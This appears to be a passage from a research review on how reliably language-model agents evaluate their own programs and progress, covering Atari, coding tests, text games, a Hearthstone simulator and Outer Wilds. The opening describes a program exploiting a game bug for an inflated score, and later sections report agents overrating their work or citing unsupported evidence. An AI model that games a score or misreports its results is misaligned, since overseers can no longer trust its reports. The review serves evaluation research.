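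Score exploits are more serious, because they affect the standard that researchers use to judge the agent. Suppose an agent's Q\*bert tests check that the program finishes levels, but the program exploits the bug instead. The self-score would be low and the hidden score enormous, so the usual comparison would count the agent as underestimating its program, even though its tests are closer to what the designers wanted than the hidden score is. Exploits can't explain why agents overestimate their programs, which is what Guo and colleagues mostly found.

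ALE pauses the game while the agent chooses an action. This has little effect on how an agent evaluates its own programs, but easy restarts do matter. An agent with access to the game can check a claim about its program by playing thirty more games, which takes minutes. An agent that skips this check misses an unusually easy chance to find its mistake.

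## Whether unreliable self-evaluation also appears outside Atari

Self-evaluation also goes wrong outside Atari, but in different ways. In the Atari experiment of Guo and colleagues, bad programs passed tests that were too easy. In ordinary coding, models have written wrong tests and then broken correct programs to satisfy them. When agents built their own simulator of an online card game, one version did very well in the simulator, but its rating fell when it played real people.

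### Wrong tests in ordinary coding

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave four language models short programming problems from benchmarks including HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises. For each problem, the model wrote a program and ten tests. If the program failed, the model saw the details of a failed test and revised the program, up to twice. For comparison, the researchers repeated this with the benchmark's own tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved out of the 164 in a strict version of HumanEval.

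| Model | First program | Revised with own tests | Revised with benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 79.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 67.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 75.6 | 84.1 |

All four models did worse after revising with their own tests. The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated, because the benchmark tests also count towards the final score, but they show that the models were able to use accurate feedback.

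The cause was mostly false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted the right output in 89 percent of its tests, but only 57 percent of its sets of ten tests were free of errors. Its first program was wrong on 11 percent of the problems. So on at least 32 percent of the problems, a correct program was checked against at least one wrong test. At least three in four of the reported failures were therefore false, and a model that trusts them will damage programs that already work.

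On harder problems, a failed test is more likely to mean that the program is wrong. GPT-4o's success rate on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.0 to 49.1 percent when the model learned only that its program had failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 55.8 to 49.3 percent when it saw the details of its failed tests. These are 2024 models, and newer ones probably write better tests.

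Running a test can help even if its expected answer is wrong. In another condition, Chen and colleagues hid the verdict and showed the model the values of the program's variables at each stage. All four models improved on LiveCodeBench, but by at most 1.6 percentage points after two revisions. Coding agents seem to use tests in a similar way. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen and Peng, 2026) studied 5,000 attempts by six models to fix real software issues. The agents' test files contained many more statements that print values than statements that check conditions. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote new test files, yet it fixed nearly as many issues as the best model.

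*REAgent* (2026) reports that model-written tests substantially improve the results of its system for fixing software issues, even though many of the tests are wrong. A software issue comes with a description of the fault, so a test can at least check whether the fault is still there, whereas an agent with a low score in Breakout has no description of what went wrong.

### Judging single moves in text games

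In *S³Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play seven text games and judge their own moves instead of writing tests. With each move, the model predicted how many points it would earn, and the researchers hid the true reward. The model practised for 30 episodes under lenient rules. After every three episodes, it played three evaluation games, usually under stricter rules or on a harder board.

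Because the predictions and rewards are in the same units, this experiment can measure overconfidence directly, unlike a pass rate on Atari tests. The table covers 116,117 moves and shows only whether the model correctly predicted whether it would earn any points at all.

| Game | Right | Expected points, got none | Expected none, got points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49.6% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Trust Evolution | 66.5% | 29.1% | 4.4% |
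| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Nullify | 82.7% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| Tetris | 84.6% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Snake | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% | 8.7% |

The models were too optimistic in five games and too pessimistic in two, Minesweeper and Plants vs. Zombies. They did worst in Chess, which here is a puzzle about the positions of pieces on a 15 × 15 board, and in Trust Evolution, where the reward depends on an opponent's hidden strategy. The high figures in the other games overstate the models' skill, because many moves earn no reward and are easy to predict.

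#### Whether judging errors limit improvement

More accurate judgments did not lead to more improvement. For each block of three practice episodes, Shi and colleagues compared the accuracy of the model's judgments with the change in its next evaluation score, and found a correlation of −0.010. A score based on three evaluation games is noisy, but the comparison covers roughly 980 blocks, which is enough to reveal a moderate relationship.

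This doesn't prove that judging errors are harmless. A strong model may judge its moves well but have little room to improve, which would hide any benefit of good judgment. Revealing the true rewards in half of the runs would be a better test. Still, the result fits the Atari evidence that an accurate score is not enough for improvement. The agents of Ahmed and colleagues saw their true returns but made many bad edits.

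Shi and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own practice games, using its own judgments to choose the examples. Its score in Trust Evolution rose from 0 to as high as 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, it fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and stayed there for all 19 rounds. Possible causes include bad judgments and overfitting to the easier practice rules. Whatever the cause, comparing the new weights with the old ones would have shown the drop after one round.

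#### A judge that ignores what it should measure

A judge can also return plausible scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. Wang and Qi examined a gate in their own platform, in which a language model scores the diversity of training data before another model learns from it. The gate was supposed to penalize unbalanced data, but in the deployed setting imbalance had no effect on its scores, and nobody had noticed because it always returned one.

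The proposed remedy is to remove the property that the gate is supposed to measure and check that the score drops. Researchers could easily do this on Atari by swapping left and right in a working Breakout program. If the agent's tests still pass, they don't measure steering.

### A simulator that the agents built themselves

In Hearthstone Battlegrounds, eight players buy and arrange creatures that then fight automatically. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AutoTavern, a team of language-model agents that wrote a simulator of this game, created simulated opponents and trained a neural network to play. The agents scored each version of the network in an exam, a large set of games in their simulator. Most versions then played ranked games against people, so the researchers could compare the exam scores with an outside measure.

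The exam results and the live rating moved in opposite directions for the tenth version. It won 24.2 percent of its exam games, compared with 12.8 percent for the version before it, but its live rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 in 32 games. The drop is weaker evidence of a bad exam because 18 of those games had software failures in the program that connects the network to the game. The agents attributed the drop partly to those failures and partly to weak play early in the game, which the exam had not revealed.

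Ma and Wang report other errors in the agents' measurements:

- A search method that tried out moves in copies of the game seemed to add 23.6 percentage points to the share of games won. The copies contained the state of the random number generator, so the search could see future shop offers and fights. With fresh random numbers, the gain disappeared (−0.65 ± 1.14 points).
- The best of many saved versions appeared to gain 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used to choose it, but lost 0.7 points on new seeds.
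- The exam once matched the live results only because two errors cancelled out. The simulated opponents were too strong late in the game, and the simulator also exaggerated how fast the network's own side grew.

The last error is the most worrying for anyone who uses a hidden audit, because agreement between two scores is normally evidence that both are right.

Despite these errors, the live rating rose from 6,000 to about 15,000, among the top 100 on the server. Live games led to 184 fixes, 73 of which corrected differences in how the simulator and the live program represented the same situation for the network. The agents' self-made tests became useful because the agents kept correcting them against outside results.

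It is less clear how much the live games contributed, because there was no comparison run without them. In one experiment, training against opponents adjusted to match live games raised the share of exam wins from 20.9 to 27.2 percent. But the researchers had adjusted the exam opponents in the same way, which favours that kind of training.

### Correct answers without supporting evidence

An agent may also be wrong about how it learned something. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tests this in Outer Wilds, a game about exploring a small solar system. Every 22 minutes the sun explodes and the world resets, so the player keeps only what they have learned. An agent using GPT-6.1 Sol played eight loops and kept written records. After each loop, it answered 164 questions about the game. For each answer, it had to cite the recorded frames and the location where it learned the fact, or state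 that it lacked evidence.

Between the first and eighth loops, the agent's correct answers rose from 24 (14.6 percent) to 44 (26.8 percent). Two language models judged whether the recordings it cited supported those answers. They accepted the evidence for 18 or 19 of the 24 correct answers after the first loop, but for only 26 to 30 of the 44 (59 to 68 percent) after the eighth. The agent therefore gained 20 correct answers, but at most 12 supported ones.

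The agent was weak at explaining where its knowledge came from but much better at deciding when to answer. After the last loop, it answered only 48 questions and got 44 right. So, unlike the Atari agents with their near-perfect test scores, it did not generally overrate its knowledge.

Some of the unsupported answers may come from the model's training data, since Outer Wilds was released in 2019 and has a detailed public wiki. The judges may have wrongly marked others as unsupported. A cited frame can show the right character without naming it, and an automatic check can reject evidence that the agent recorded while moving. The experiment also had only one run per condition.

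The measures of progress also conflicted on whether the agent was still learning. It revealed nine of the facts in the game's log by the third loop and none afterwards, while the number of places it had reached grew from 44 to 57. The record count would have suggested steady learning, since it grew from 618 to 1,046, but the agent never wrote a record to resolve a contradiction.

### Bad edits when the score is real

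In Yang and colleagues' programming competition, agents could test up to 16 versions of a program against the whole archive of human-written opponents. The opponents and their ratings never changed, and each agent's best version counted as its result, so a later bad edit could not lower that result.

Yang and colleagues plot each version's rating and don't count harmful edits, but their list of milestones for GLM-5.3's run of Dorado allows a rough count. Eight of the 16 versions set a new best. If all the versions had been equally good, luck would have produced only two or three new bests, so the run made real progress even though about half of its versions failed to improve on the best so far.

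Later edits can have a much lower success rate. The researchers allowed up to 32 more evaluations in four games where GLM-5.3 had done poorly. No new version beat the old best in two games, and in the other two the program rose from 26th to 19th place and from 9th to 6th.

In all three games tested, the agents also did better with detailed replays than when they learned only whether they had won their practice matches. In the competition's own Pacman game, they were rated 2,236 with replays and 1,710 with only the results. But two runs of that game with apparently identical settings ended at 2,097 and 2,704, so a single comparison there is weak evidence.

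These results don't measure self-evaluation, because the agents did not have to score themselves. The rankings may also overstate how good the programs are, since the same opponents supplied the feedback and the final rating. A program could exploit those opponents' habits and do worse against new ones.

### Gains that appear when nothing has changed

Measuring the same model twice can produce apparent gains and losses. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem and random sampling turned off. On the second test, the model solved six problems it had failed on the first and failed nine it had solved. Most such changes came from the way servers process many requests together. In another test, sending requests one at a time reduced changed results from 16 to 4.

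More attempts per problem don't remove the effect if researchers count any success as a new ability. The unchanged model tried 60 difficult competition problems 128 times each and never solved 25 of them. In a second set of 128 attempts, it solved seven of those 25, each exactly once. By a measure that other researchers use, it had expanded its abilities by 28 percent without any training.

Requiring two successes did not fully solve this. No problem met that standard in the first comparison, but the false rate averaged 5.8 percent over 110 comparisons between tests of the unchanged model. Xu and colleagues instead combined 11 tests of the original model, or 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each problem's success rate had risen. This method produced no false gains when they held out each of the original tests in turn.

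The method also detected real losses. One form of self-training, which keeps the model's own solutions when the final answer is right, raised average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on 1,163 problems. This average gain hid the model's failure on 106 problems that it had solved before. An unchanged model typically appeared to lose eight.

Another of their experiments closely parallels the Atari self-scores. The model answered each practice problem eight times, treated the most common answer as correct, and was rewarded for matching it. In one run, the votes became more unanimous and the accuracy of the agreed answers rose from 77.9 to 85.1 percent. While this training signal appeared to improve, the model was falling into endless repetition, and the share of evaluation answers that hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 percent.

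Atari researchers could run the same kind of control by scoring one unchanged program on thirty new games in each of ten rounds, which takes only 300 games. The drop from its highest round score to its last would show how much apparent forgetting comes from luck. S³Gym also needs a control, because one of its measures adds up every rise above the starting score and ignores every fall below it. If evaluation scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a model that never changes would still have an area of about 15 over 30 practice episodes.

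### What Atari offers and what it lacks

A test of thirty Breakout games takes minutes, while AutoTavern's 392 live games took two weeks. The Outer Wilds agent needed 2,509 decisions for one run of eight loops. Because Atari games are quick to run, researchers can repeat whole experiments and measure noise, although most have done only a few runs. Short coding problems are also quick to test, but a pass or fail on each one gives less detail than a game score.

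ALE runs the original game code, so researchers don't have to rebuild the rules. AutoTavern's agents had to rebuild them, and their mistakes affected both training and testing. In Outer Wilds, language models had to judge the evidence, and they agreed on only 62 percent of the correct answers in the run where Gemini 4 Argon was the player. Scoring Breakout doesn't require a judge, but the score doesn't show what the agent knows or where it learned it, which AstronautBench tries to measure.

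Atari is a weak test of novelty because text about its games has been in models' training data for years. Outer Wilds has the same problem. The competition games are much less familiar, and half of the difficult problems in *Phantom Gains* come from a 2026 exam held after the model's training data ended.

Breakout has no opponent, and Pong's computer player always follows the same rules. Human players in Hearthstone can change their strategies, so a test that was accurate last week may become misleading. The frozen programs in Yang and colleagues' competition are more varied opponents than Pong's but cannot adapt, which makes scores easier to compare over time but less informative about play against people.

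Fixing software is the closest of these tasks to paid work. Its hidden tests can miss faults, and the right behaviour is sometimes a matter of opinion. An Atari experiment avoids that uncertainty, but it can't show how an agent would judge its work when the people who asked for it are unsure what they want.
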